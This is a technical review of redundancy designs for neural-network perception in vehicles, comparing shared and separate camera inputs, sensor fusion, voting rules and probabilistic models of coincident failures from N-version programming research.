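# Shared camera input, separate inputs and sensor fusion in redundant neural perception

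## Ways to add redundancy to a perception system

Automated cars use neural networks to detect what is around them, and developers are bringing the same technique to trains and aircraft. Such a network, called a perception model, takes in sensor data (usually camera images) and outputs descriptions of the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead" or "traffic light, red". Engineers train the model on examples, but these don't include most of what a vehicle meets on the road. Some outputs will therefore be wrong, and nobody can list in advance which ones.

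Safety engineers usually guard against the failure of a part by fitting more than one. Perception systems can add this redundancy in several ways. With a shared input, several models process the same camera image. With input variation, each model gets its own image. With sensor fusion, the vehicle combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and passes the result to one or more models. These designs protect against different faults, so one that protects well against a bad model may do nothing about a dirty lens.

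### From the lens to the brakes

When a car approaches a red traffic light, the camera's lens focuses light from the lamp onto the image sensor, and the camera's electronics turn it into a frame. Software maps the pixels to directions in the world. The perception model returns a labelled box around the traffic light. If there are several models, a voter combines their outputs into one, or withholds an output when they disagree. Planning software then computes a path that ends at the stop line, and control software turns the path into braking.

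A camera in perfect order can still deliver a frame with no readable signal if a lorry hides the traffic light or low sun washes it out. The optics can also fail. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) lists blur, condensation, dirt on the inside or outside of the lens, and brightness failures, which range from a wholly black image to a wholly white one and arise when the shutter, diaphragm or iris breaks. Calibration faults are harder to notice. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes them as errors or slow drift in a sensor's intrinsic parameters (the geometry of lens and chip), extrinsic parameters (where the camera sits and points) and radiometric parameters (how brightness becomes pixel values). A camera knocked slightly sideways still gives a sharp picture, but the system may assign the red light to the wrong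 lane.

Timing also matters, especially where data from two sensors have to match, because a late frame accurately shows the scene only as it was earlier. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) report this problem from simulation tests of a self-driving golf cart. They tried to synchronise the camera detections and lidar data using time stamps, but only partly succeeded because of the overall lag.

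Tests with the same golf cart showed a fault in the model itself. In a small test hall, the engineers stood a panel printed with the back of a car in front of the cart. The cart's detector, a version of the widely used YOLO network, often labelled the whole panel "bed". Bloomfield and colleagues thought the likely reason was the blank white space around the printed car, a context unlike that of the training images. Hardware faults can also damage a good model after training, for instance when radiation flips bits in the stored weights. The voter is last in the chain, and every output has to pass through it.

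### N-version programming and what training changes

The idea of running several different models side by side comes from software engineering. In 1977 Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen described N-version programming, in which separate teams write two or more programs to one specification, and the system runs them all and compares the results. A second copy of the same program helps if a processor breaks, but not if the program contains a mistake, because both copies give the same wrong answer. Boiten (2015), in *Diversity and Adjudication*, distinguishes replication, which uses identical systems, from diversity, which uses different implementations of one specification. If one version fails and the others outvote it, the system has masked the fault. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an ideal case in which versions fail rarely and independently of one another,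 so the probability that a majority fails falls exponentially as their number grows. The paper adds that this benefit depends entirely on the independence.

Machida (2019), in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, applied N-version programming to neural networks and pointed to two differences. Programmers write a program from a specification, whereas a model is trained on examples, so its errors come mostly from the training data and the learning algorithm. In N-version programming, a mistake in the shared specification could affect every version. Shared training data creates a similar risk, since two networks trained on the same labelled images can inherit the same gaps.

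The other difference is that a trained model is sensitive to small changes in its input, which gives designers a new option. A model can be wrong on one image of a scene and right on another taken half a metre to the side. Two copies of one network may therefore be useful if each receives a different frame, although a second copy is useless on the same frame. Machida's group at the University of Tsukuba illustrates this on its page *N-version Machine Learning System* with 980 images of the handwritten digit 0. The group ran one network with added noise and with the images slightly rotated, and only one image was misclassified every time. Handwritten digits are far easier to recognise than a junction in the rain, so the example demonstrates the effect but is little guide to its size on a road.

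Training also makes diversity less stable than it is in ordinary software. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that sorts internet traffic into clean sessions and attacks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7 to 99 per cent, but it now misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test items that it had classified correctly before. If retraining a camera network introduced errors in cases that the lidar channel already got wrong, both channels would fail where previously only one did. The group did not observe this between a camera and a lidar, but it found no evidence to rule it out.

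### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause makes several redundant parts fail. The nuclear industry has studied these failures for decades because reactor safety depends on backup systems not all failing together. *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009), an International Atomic Energy Agency report on instrumentation and control (I&C) in power plants, gives two conditions for such a failure. Several components must contain the same latent fault, and some event must trigger it in all of them at nearly the same time, with no chance of repair in between.

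One trigger for hidden faults is what the IAEA calls the signal trajectory, the history of a system's inputs and internal states. A combination of inputs and states that nobody tested can set off a fault that has been hidden for years. The IAEA advises varying the signal trajectory between redundant channels so that the dangerous combination does not occur in all of them at once.

In perception, the latent fault is a weakness that two models share, such as poor performance on traffic lights of an unfamiliar shape, and the trigger is a frame that exposes it. If a system sends the same frame to all its models, they all receive the trigger at once. A designer can use different models to make a shared weakness less likely, give the models different images to make a simultaneous trigger less likely, or do both.

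A dirty lens can make all the models fail even if they have no weakness in common, because the information about the lamp is lost before any of them receives the frame. The IAEA treats this as a failure spreading through a shared resource. Its examples include bad data from a sensor and a common clock whose failure can upset the timing of all redundant processors at once. If each model has its own camera, the models no longer share a lens, but they still share a clock.

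Nuclear regulators have pooled their records of common-cause failures since the 1990s. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,197 events. In 173 of them, about 8 per cent, every redundant component failed at the same time. In another 267, at least two components failed completely, but not all. Most of these components are pumps, diesel generators and valves, so the rates do not carry over to neural networks. Digital control equipment is a closer comparison, but it accounts for only ten events, five of which were complete failures. That is too few to estimate a rate, though the proportion is what one would expect if every channel runs the same software.

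### The designs

Machida's laboratory explains the options with the example of a car that has two cameras and two models and must recognise a traffic signal. Machida named the three possible arrangements DMSI (double model with single input), SMDI (single model with double input) and DMDI (double model with double input). Each extends to three or more versions. Vehicle makers choose from a wider range that also includes sensor fusion and fully separate sensor channels.

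| Design | At the red light | Faults it can mask or expose | Faults that reach every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several models, one image (DMSI) | Each network classifies the same frame | A weakness peculiar to one model; damaged weights in one model | A hidden lamp, glare, dirt, blur, a calibration error, a late frame; gaps in common training data |
| One model, several images (SMDI) | One network classifies a frame from the left camera and one from the right | Dirt on one lens; a lorry that blocks one view only; an error peculiar to one frame | Any weakness of the model that both frames trigger; fog |
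| Several models, each with its own image (DMDI) | Network A classifies the left frame, network B the right | Faults of one camera or of one model | Fog or low sun; gaps in common training data; a common clock |
| Sensors fused, one model | One network receives combined camera, lidar and radar data | Loss of one sensor, if another measures the same thing and the network can cope without the first | Every fault of the model or of the fusion step, as there is no second version |
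| Sensors fused, several models | Each network receives the same combined data | As with one model, and also a weakness peculiar to one network | Wrong alignment or time stamps in the fusion step; a dead camera, as far as colour is concerned |
| Separate sensor channels | Two complete chains, each with its own sensors, report on the junction | Faults anywhere in one chain, from lens to detection | Severe conditions that affect all sensors; common power or clock; common training data |

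Whether two sensors are redundant depends on what the car needs to detect. Lidar and radar measure where objects are and, directly or over time, how they move. They do not detect the colour of a traffic light, so a channel built on them can confirm that a lorry is crossing the junction, but only another camera can check whether the signal is red.

A DMDI system resembles one with separate sensor channels, but its parts may share more. Two cameras may feed one computer and share a calibration routine and a clock, and the system brings the models' outputs together at the level of single detections. A separate sensor channel produces its own complete picture of the surroundings and uses nothing from the other channels. Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, has built its self-driving car design around such channels. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend something similar, with sensors from different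 manufacturers on independent channels, but they warn against assuming that the channels will then fail independently.

Preparing and maintaining several different models is often very expensive, which Machida gives as a reason to run a single model on several images. Extra images also add expense and a processing overhead that designers cannot neglect, according to Wakigami, Machida and Phung-Duc (2023) in *Reliability and Performance Evaluation of Two-input Machine Learning Systems*. A cheaper option is to make altered copies of one image, by adding noise or rotating it slightly, instead of taking a second photograph. This may correct a model's error on a particular frame, but all the copies come from the same lens, so dirt on the lens affects every one.

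### Fused and shared are different properties

An input can be both fused and shared, although people easily take the two terms for opposites. It is fused if it combines data from several sensors rather than one, and shared if all model versions receive it rather than only one.

In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2024) state that they give all models in their driving simulation the same sensor data and leave input variation aside. They add that in some systems a fusion component could combine data from different sensors before forwarding them to the models. The models in such a system would still share the same fused input.

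Three models can share one camera frame or each have their own camera. They can also share one fused set of camera, lidar and radar data, or each fuse data from their own set of sensors. The last option is the most expensive and comes close to separate sensor channels.

Sharing a fused input has an advantage over sharing a camera frame. If glare hides a pedestrian from the camera, all three models may still be able to use the lidar points. But the fusion step is another component that all the models depend on. If it places the lidar points half a metre off, or pairs them with an old frame, every model receives the same error, which may be one that neither sensor would have produced alone. Fusion makes the shared input less likely to lack something important, but the models' errors can still coincide because they share that input.

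### Voting, masking and detecting

A system with several models needs a rule for combining their outputs into one. For a traffic light, each model can return a single class, such as red or green. Object detection is harder because each model returns a list of boxes, and the voter must first decide which boxes refer to the same object. The usual procedure, described by Nagao and Machida (2026) in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, is to pool all the boxes, group those with the same label and enough overlap, and apply one of three rules to each group. The affirmative rule keeps an object if any model detected it, the consensus rule if at least half did, and the unanimous rule only if all did.

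With two versions, consensus and affirmative voting give the same result, because "at least half" means one. Other systems require more than half of the versions to agree. The result also depends on the overlap threshold, where overlap is the area common to two boxes divided by the area they cover together. Nagao and Machida set the threshold at 0.5, while Wen and colleagues required more than 0.8. Under a strict threshold, two models can both detect the car ahead and still count as disagreeing because their boxes around it differ.

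Nagao and Machida give the example of two detectors applied to a picture of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. The affirmative rule returns the person and the bicycle, the unanimous rule returns only the person, and no rule returns the dog. The coverage of errors is the share of cases in which at least one version is right, here two out of three. No voter can be right more often than that, or less often than the share of cases that all versions get right, here one out of three.

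The best rule depends on which mistake is worse. If the car stops whenever any version returns "red", it runs the light only when all versions miss it, but it also stops for every false alarm. A single mistaken brake command brought Bloomfield and colleagues' golf cart to a complete halt, and they proposed that it should react only to several commands in a row. Requiring all versions to return "red" before the car stops leads to fewer needless stops but more missed lights.

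Two versions can expose a fault but not mask it. If one returns "red" and the other "green", the system has found a disagreement but can't determine which output to discard. It must then fall back on something safe or give one version priority. The golf cart relied on its lidar to measure distance and used the stereo camera as a check. A third version allows a majority vote, so two correct outputs can mask one wrong one. If one of the three models stops working completely, the voter of Wen and colleagues requires the remaining two to agree.

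Machida counts a two-version system as failed only when both outputs are wrong, so a split between a right and a wrong output counts as a success in the reliability figures. That is fair if the car can respond sensibly to the disagreement, but less so if it keeps its speed and acceleration when the output is withheld, as in the simulation by Wen and colleagues.

Three versions can also return three different answers, in which case a strict majority vote gives no output. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) discusses this case. Weighted voting gives better models more weight. Soft voting adds up the probabilities that the models assign to each class, which uses more information, but those probabilities may not match the true chance of being right. The paper also bases the weights on how much harm a mistake would cause,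 since reading a speed limit of 20 as 70 is much worse than confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing.

All these refinements rely on disagreement, so they don't help when channels make the same error at the same time. Bloomfield and colleagues recall character recognition experiments from the 1990s in which the value of diversity depended on whether channels that failed together gave the same wrong answer or different ones. If two models return "green" and "off" for a red light, their disagreement at least reveals a problem. If two out of three return "green", they outvote the one that is right. If dirt hides the lamp in the single frame they share, all three may return "no signal", and the voter passes this on as a unanimous result.

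All the versions share the voter. Wen and colleagues assume that it runs on a trustworthy component and never fails, and they assume the same of the sensors. The assumption about the voter is reasonable for a simple majority rule on well-protected hardware, but less so for more elaborate rules. Boiten warns that complex voting functions can defeat the purpose of diversity because they can fail too.

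## The probability that two models fail together

Suppose two models each misread one traffic light in a hundred. If their errors are independent, both misread the same light about once in ten thousand, because independent probabilities multiply. In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether failures are independent in ordinary software by running 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three versions that took a majority vote still failed, on average, about a tenth as often as single versions, although some groups did worse than some single versions.

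### Why separately built versions fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a mathematical reason to expect this. In their model, the input, X, is drawn at random from the mix of situations that the system meets in use, and the version is drawn at random from all the versions that developers might have produced. For a perception model, these versions could be all the networks that a team might obtain by changing the random starting weights, the network's layout or the sample of training images.

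The difficulty function θ(x) is the share of this population that fails on input x. θ might be 0.001 for a clear image of a red light at noon and 0.6 for an image of a lamp half hidden by a branch. The average of θ over all inputs, p = E[θ(X)], is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a randomly chosen input.

Now draw two versions independently and give both the same input x. Each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². For this one input the versions really are independent: anyone who knows θ(x) learns nothing about the second version from a failure of the first. In use, however, nobody knows in advance which input will come, so the probability that matters is the average over inputs:

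P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = p² + Var θ(X)

The second step uses the definition of variance. If the versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be p². Variance is never negative, so the true probability can't be lower than p². Eckhardt and Lee prove that it equals p² only if θ is the same for every input that can occur. If some inputs are harder than others, the versions' errors are correlated, even if the developers worked in strict isolation.

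Dividing by p gives the probability that the second version fails once the first has failed:

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = p + Var θ(X) / p

When one version fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the second version is more likely to fail too. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally common. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

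The difference is tiny for the coins because the difficulty hardly varies. It is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. Littlewood and colleagues construct a case with five possible inputs. One accounts for 99 per cent of use and no version fails on it, while the other four have difficulties between 0.1 and 0.7. A single version then fails with probability 0.0058, and two versions fail together with probability 0.0037. If their failures were independent, the probability of failing together would be 0.000034. Adding the second version therefore prevents about a third of the failures, compared with more than 99 per cent under independence.

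A low failure rate therefore does not show that the versions fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee stress that independence depends on how much the difficulty θ varies across inputs. The difficulty also depends on how the versions are made. A gap in the training data the versions share raises θ for the affected inputs, which adds to the variance.

The same reasoning applies to larger systems with an odd number of versions and a majority vote. Such a system fails on input x when more than half of its versions fail. Each version fails with probability θ(x), and the overall failure probability is again the average over inputs. Eckhardt and Lee work through a population whose versions fail on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average. No version fails on 98.98 per cent of inputs, and a tenth of the versions fail on the hardest ones. Using five versions reduces the failure probability about a hundredfold,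 compared with more than a hundred-thousandfold if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 versions, instead of the five needed under independence.

Adding versions can make failure more likely. If more than half of the population fails on an input, a larger group is more likely to have a wrong majority. In perception, such an input might be a new type of signal that most networks trained on older pictures would misread. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the failure probability is lowest with seven versions and rises when more are added.

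The theory explains why failures are correlated but doesn't give the size of the correlation. Estimating θ(x) for a real project would require running many versions on the same input, and few companies would pay dozens of programming teams to write the same program. This is easier with neural networks because a team can retrain one network many times at modest cost, but the result only measures difficulty for networks made in that way. Even a perfect estimate would describe an average pair, and the pair in a particular car may be better or worse. The carmaker therefore can't infer from two failure rates of one in a thousand that the pair fails once in a million. According to Littlewood and colleagues, someone has to measure how often that pair fails together.

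### Making the versions differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's developers all draw from one population. Engineers can instead insist on different methods, such as another programming language or, for networks, another architecture and another set of training images. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. Each method, A or B, has its own difficulty function and its own average failure probability, and the pair fails with probability

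P(both fail) = E[θA(X) θB(X)] = pA pB + Cov(θA(X), θB(X))

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. It is negative if B tends to do well where A does badly, in which case the pair fails together less often than two independent versions would.

If network A fails on 2 per cent of images by day and 10 per cent by night, network B has the opposite pattern, and day and night are equally common, each network fails on 6 per cent of images overall. If their failures were independent overall, both would fail together with probability 0.0036. If failures are instead independent within day and within night, A and B fail together with probability 0.0020, because one of them is always in its better lighting condition. Under the same assumption, two networks of type A fail together with probability 0.0052.

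Mixing methods also has a weaker but guaranteed benefit. Since (θA − θB)² is never negative, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair. The guarantee covers only that average, so if B is much worse than A, two versions of A may still be the better choice, even though they share more weaknesses.

Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental programs. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative for programs from a planted-error experiment, which Littlewood and colleagues consider rather contrived. They saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application, and in most tests on camera images, networks' errors have overlapped more than they would by chance. The theory is even less helpful for majority votes among three versions. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for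 the best mix of methods, and one can construct cases in which three methods do worse than one.

### Two images of one scene

In all these formulas, both versions receive the same input. If each model has its own camera, they instead receive two images of one scene. The extension to this case below is a new derivation, not a published result, but closely similar mathematics has been used in hardware reliability.

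*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a model by Hughes of identical components that work in varying environments. The example is an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, either of which is enough. If the first pump fails to start, conditions are probably stressful for all pumps of that type, so the second is more likely to fail than usual. In perception, a camera with its neural network corresponds to a pump, and the scene corresponds to the environment.

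Let S be the scene, meaning everything that the two images have in common, such as the junction, the weather and the state of the lamp. Let g(S) = E[θ(X) | S] be the average difficulty of the images that a camera might take of that scene. Assume that, once the scene is fixed, the two images are independent draws from those possible images. Two independently chosen versions, each with its own image, then fail independently with probability g(S) each. Averaging over scenes gives

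separate images: P(both fail) = E[g(S)²] = p² + Var g(S)

shared image: P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = p² + Var θ(X)

A standard identity splits the variance of difficulty into a part between scenes and a part within them:

Var θ(X) = Var g(S) + E[Var(θ(X) | S)]

The last term is the gain from giving each version its own image. It measures how much difficulty varies between images of the same scene, and it is never negative. A raindrop covering the lamp in one frame contributes to this term. Fog makes every image of the scene hard, so it contributes to Var g(S), which remains in the formula however many cameras the car has.

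A numerical example shows how large the two parts can be. Suppose that θ = 0.5 for hard images and θ = 0.01 for all others. In 5 per cent of scenes every image is hard, and in the remaining scenes each image is hard with probability 0.0526. One image in ten is then hard, half of them because of the scene and half because of the particular frame. A single version fails with probability p = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059.

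On a shared image, two versions fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.0251. With separate images, g is 0.5 in the hard scenes and 0.0526 × 0.5 + 0.9474 × 0.01 = 0.0358 in the other scenes. The probability that both versions fail is then 0.05 × 0.5² + 0.95 × 0.0358² = 0.0137. The table also includes the result for a majority vote among three versions, calculated in the same way.

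| Input | Two versions: both fail | Three versions: majority fails |
|---|---|---|
| One shared image | 0.0251 | 0.0503 |
| A separate image for each version | 0.0137 | 0.0286 |
| Independent errors, for comparison | 0.0035 | 0.0100 |

Separate images reduce joint failures by almost half, but the two models still fail together four times as often as two independent versions would. Of the remaining joint failure probability of 0.0137, scenes that are hard in every image contribute 0.0125. A better camera position can't remove that part, but a different kind of sensor might if it makes those scenes easier.

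On a shared image, a majority vote lowers the probability of failure surprisingly little, from 0.059 for a single version to 0.0503. On a hard image, each version has an even chance of being wrong, and so does a majority vote among three. Nearly all the benefit comes from easy images, on which a single version rarely fails anyway.

Camera failures also add to the joint failure probability. If both versions depend on one camera that goes blind with probability 0.001, both fail whenever it does, which adds about 0.001. With two cameras that fail independently, the probability that one is blind is about 0.002, but both versions then fail only if the version with the working camera errs on its own image, which adds about 0.0001. Both figures are small compared with the contribution of hard images. But a blind camera usually stays blind, so these failures last for many frames in a row, and a planner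 can't avoid them by waiting for a better frame.

The weakest assumption is that the images are independent once the scene is fixed. Two cameras behind the same windscreen may capture the same reflection, and consecutive frames from one camera are often nearly identical. Counting such a shared disturbance as part of the scene raises Var g(S) and reduces the gain. In the example, the joint failure probability would then lie between 0.0137, for images that share only the scene, and 0.0251, for images that are effectively copies.

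For versions from two different methods, the gain from separate images becomes E[Cov(θA(X), θB(X) | S)], which can be negative. If A fails on dark frames and B on overexposed ones, at least one of them should work on any shared frame. With separate cameras, A may get a dark frame and B an overexposed one, so both fail. A shared image can therefore be better, but only when each model tends to succeed on the images where the other fails.

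### Machida's two measures

A car maker has two particular networks rather than a population of networks, and each network gets a given image either right or wrong. Machida based the 2019 reliability model on this view. In that model, the intersection of errors, α, is the number of images that both networks get wrong, divided by the number that the better network gets wrong. The conjunction of errors, β, is the probability that a network errs on a second image of the same scene, given that it erred on the first.

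If two models each have error rate f, they both fail on the same image with probability αf, because the first errs with probability f and the second also errs in a fraction α of those cases. Similarly, one model given two images fails on both with probability βf.

Two models on two images take one more step. Suppose that model 1 has erred on image 1, and ask what model 1 would have done with image 2. With probability β it would have erred there too. Image 2 is then one of model 1's errors, and model 2 shares a fraction α of those. With probability 1 − β, model 1 would have got image 2 right, and among the images that model 1 gets right, model 2 errs on a fraction f(1 − α)/(1 − f). Together:

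P(both fail) = [βα + (1 − β) f(1 − α)/(1 − f)] f

In Machida's example, f = 0.2, α = 0.5 and β = 0.4. The probability that both outputs are wrong is 0.10 for two models on one image, 0.08 for one model on two images, and 0.055 for two models on two images. If the failures were independent, it would be 0.04.

Machida's paper ends with a shorter expression for the last case, ((β − f)α + f)f, which gives 0.06 but does not follow from the derivation. When β = 1, the two images always have the same outcome, so the result should equal that of a shared image, αf = 0.10, but the short expression gives 0.12. *Reliability Model and Analysis for Triple-model with Triple-input Machine Learning System* (Wen and Machida, 2022) uses the longer, correct form.

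The correction changes the answer to a practical question, namely when two models do better on one shared image than on two separate ones. According to the short expression, the shared image wins when α is below f/(1 − β + f), which is 0.25 in the example. According to the full derivation, it wins when α is below f, here 0.20, whatever the value of β (as long as β is less than 1). Rearranging the formula shows why:

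P(both fail) = f² + [(β − f)/(1 − f)] × (α − f) f

The first term is the probability that both models fail if their failures are independent. The product (α − f)f is how much a shared image adds to that probability. The bracket is the correlation between one model's errors on the two images, which is 0 for unrelated images and 1 for images with the same outcome. Separate images therefore shrink the added probability towards zero, in the example to a quarter of its size.

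Shrinking the excess reduces joint failures only if α is above f. If α is below f, the models fail together less often than chance would produce, and using separate images loses part of that benefit. When α = 0, for example, the models never fail on the same image, but with separate images and β = 0.4, both fail with probability 0.03.

Similar algebra shows that two models on two images beat one model on two images whenever β is above f. That design is therefore the best of the three in the ordinary case, where errors are positively correlated both between models and between images. If a maker can use only one kind of diversity, the better choice under these assumptions is the one with the smaller parameter, α or β.

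*Using Diversities to Model the Reliability of N-version Machine Learning System* (Machida, 2021; published in a journal in 2023) extends the two-version model. It compares the designs in a compact matrix form and finds that combining two models with two inputs tends to be the most reliable "except for limiting cases". The University of Tsukuba's public summary, *Theoretical Model for Reliability Assessment of Machine Learning Systems*, calls this combination the most stable choice under generally assumed conditions. The numerical experiments use hypothetical settings, and Machida notes that in practice nobody can obtain a model's full set of errors or the true distribution of inputs.

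### How far the assumptions hold

The formula for two models on two images assumes that, when model 1 errs on both images, the second is typical of the images model 1 gets wrong. But two errors in a row suggest a hard scene, in which model 2 is also more likely to fail.

The scene example above provides a check on Machida's formula. In that example, α is 0.0251/0.059, or 0.43. If a model's errors on two images of a scene have nothing in common except the scene's difficulty, β is 0.0137/0.059, or 0.23, and the formula gives a joint failure probability of 0.0075. The true value is 0.0137, almost twice as high. The formula can therefore overstate the benefit of combining two models with two images, even when α and β are exactly right. Running both models on both images and counting the joint errors directly would avoid this problem.

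The model also treats α as a fixed property of two networks. Reliability engineers have long used a similar quantity for hardware, the β-factor, which corresponds to Machida's α. It is the probability that a failure in one channel is accompanied by failures in the others through a common cause. Littlewood cites data with values between 0.07 and 0.4. With common-cause failures, a two-out-of-three system that must fail less than once in a thousand demands would need components with a failure probability below 0.005, whereas 0.018 would be enough if failures were independent.

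Littlewood asks whether the factor stays constant as the components improve, and finds little hard evidence. Developers may remove the errors peculiar to one channel and leave the common ones. In the scene example, suppose every version improves on easy images, so that θ falls from 0.01 to 0.001 there but doesn't change on hard images. The error rate then falls from 0.059 to 0.051, but α rises from 0.43 to 0.49. An α measured on early networks may therefore be too low for their better successors, and one measured on a test set with few hard images may be too low for the road.

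The probability that an error recurs also varies from fault to fault. Ammann and Knight reran programs from the Knight and Leveson experiment on slightly altered input after each failure. Littlewood and colleagues report that the probability of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99 per cent across faults. An average β of 0.4 could therefore mean that every error has a 40 per cent chance of recurring, or that 40 per cent of errors always recur and the rest never do. The probability of two failures is the same in both cases, but in the second, adding a third image would not make failure any less likely.

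Papers define α differently. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, divide the number of common errors by the size of the larger error set, while Machida divides by the size of the smaller. If one network errs on 100 images, another on 200, and 80 are common to both, Machida's α is 0.8 and theirs is 0.4. Anyone who multiplies a published α by the better model's error rate needs to know which definition it follows.

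The System Dependability Lab (2025), Machida's group, defines reliability as the probability that the system gives no wrong output. Machida's reliability figures therefore count a disagreement as a success and leave out its consequences. A system that never gave the car an answer would be perfectly reliable by this definition.

With f = 0.2 and α = 0.5, two models given the same image are both right in 70 per cent of cases and both wrong in 10 per cent. In the remaining 20 per cent they disagree and the voter withholds its output. A single model would be right in 80 per cent of cases, so adding the second halves the rate of undetected errors but gives the car a correct answer less often. Wen and colleagues accept this because they assume the system can skip a decision and repeat it on later data. They add that their ranking of the designs does not hold where skipping is unsafe, and that safety-critical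 systems usually limit the number of skips in a row.

The formulas are too strict in one respect, because they include cases in which both models are wrong but disagree, which a voter would catch. Eckhardt and Lee deliberately counted these cases as failures because they were considering functions such as flight control, where a system that withholds its output has also failed.

### Adding a third version

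With three models and a majority vote, the system fails when at least two models err. Wen and Machida add up the joint failures of the three pairs and subtract the cases that this counts too often, because all three models erred. If the models are numbered from the lowest error rate to the highest, the result for a shared image is

P(majority fails) = α₁₂f₁ + α₁₃f₁ + α₂₃f₂ − 2α₁₂α₁₃f₁

If all error rates equal f and all intersections equal α, this becomes (3α − 2α²)f. The result exceeds f when α is between 0.5 and 1, so in that range three models that vote on a shared image do worse than one model alone. At α = 0.5, the vote and the single model have the same error rate, which is 20 per cent if f = 0.2.

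A majority vote among three models can be wrong more often than any one of them, because any two models that are wrong together can outvote a correct third. This can happen when each model shares most of its errors with one or the other of the remaining two. Different pairs then fail on different inputs, and the joint errors of the three pairs can add up to more than the errors of any single model.

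Giving each model its own image lowers the probability that any two models fail together. With β = 0.4, both models in a pair fail with probability 0.055 instead of 0.10. Wen and Machida's formula for three models on three images gives a failure probability of 0.135, which is lower than 0.20 but well above the 0.055 of a two-version system. Wen and Machida also find that two models on two images tend to be more reliable than three on three, and they attribute this to the decision rule. The two-version system can withhold its output, which counts as a success, whereas a majority vote usually produces an answer.

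Reliability also depends on how evenly the overlap is spread. A larger spread among the three values of α makes the three-version system less reliable, while a larger spread among the values of β makes it more reliable. A designer who adds a third network should therefore check its overlap with each of the other two, because two networks can be near-copies even when the average overlap is low.

The last term of the three-version formula assumes that once model 1 has erred, the errors of models 2 and 3 are independent of each other. Eckhardt and Lee's argument gives a reason to doubt this, because a hard image affects all three models. The assumption has little effect in the scene example, where the formula gives a failure probability of 0.054 for a shared image, slightly above the exact value of 0.050.

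An error in applying the formula can matter far more. Wen and colleagues apply the equal-values version to three traffic-sign networks with an average error rate of 6.3 per cent and an α of 0.37. Their reliability function multiplies one term by the error rate a second time, and the paper's figures for three intact networks imply a failure rate of 1.1 per cent. Without the extra factor, the formula gives 5.3 per cent, only a little better than one network alone. Two of the networks, with a voter that can withhold its output, would give a wrong answer in 2.3 per cent of cases.

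## Tests of several models on the same camera images

Measuring how often two versions fail together requires running both on the same inputs and counting the shared failures. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the first large experiment of this kind, which used ordinary programs. Its results are useful for comparison with the later tests on neural networks.

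### Programs that fail together

Knight and Leveson had students at two universities, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the task with one another but could choose their own methods. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not remove the same mistake from all of them. All 27 programs then ran on a million random inputs. For each input, a program produced 241 yes-or-no results, and it failed on that input if any result differed from that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

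Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, far more than chance could explain.

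Some pairs had completely overlapping failures. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them, so adding version 20 as a backup for version 8 would not have helped.

About half of the faults in the programs involved two or more versions. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. But two programs could also fail together without sharing a mistake. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined these faults in detail in *Analysis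 of faults in an N-version software experiment*. Joint failure without a shared mistake matters for neural networks, which contain no faulty line of code that two of them could have in common.

The *Reply* responds to criticism of the experiment by Algirdas Avizienis and three of his former students. They argued that the student programmers had followed no disciplined method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that better practice would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, which had found very few identical faults. The *Reply* gives only one side of the dispute, but its main answer is convincing. The Los Angeles group had counted identical faults in the code and published no test of whether failures coincided more often than by chance.

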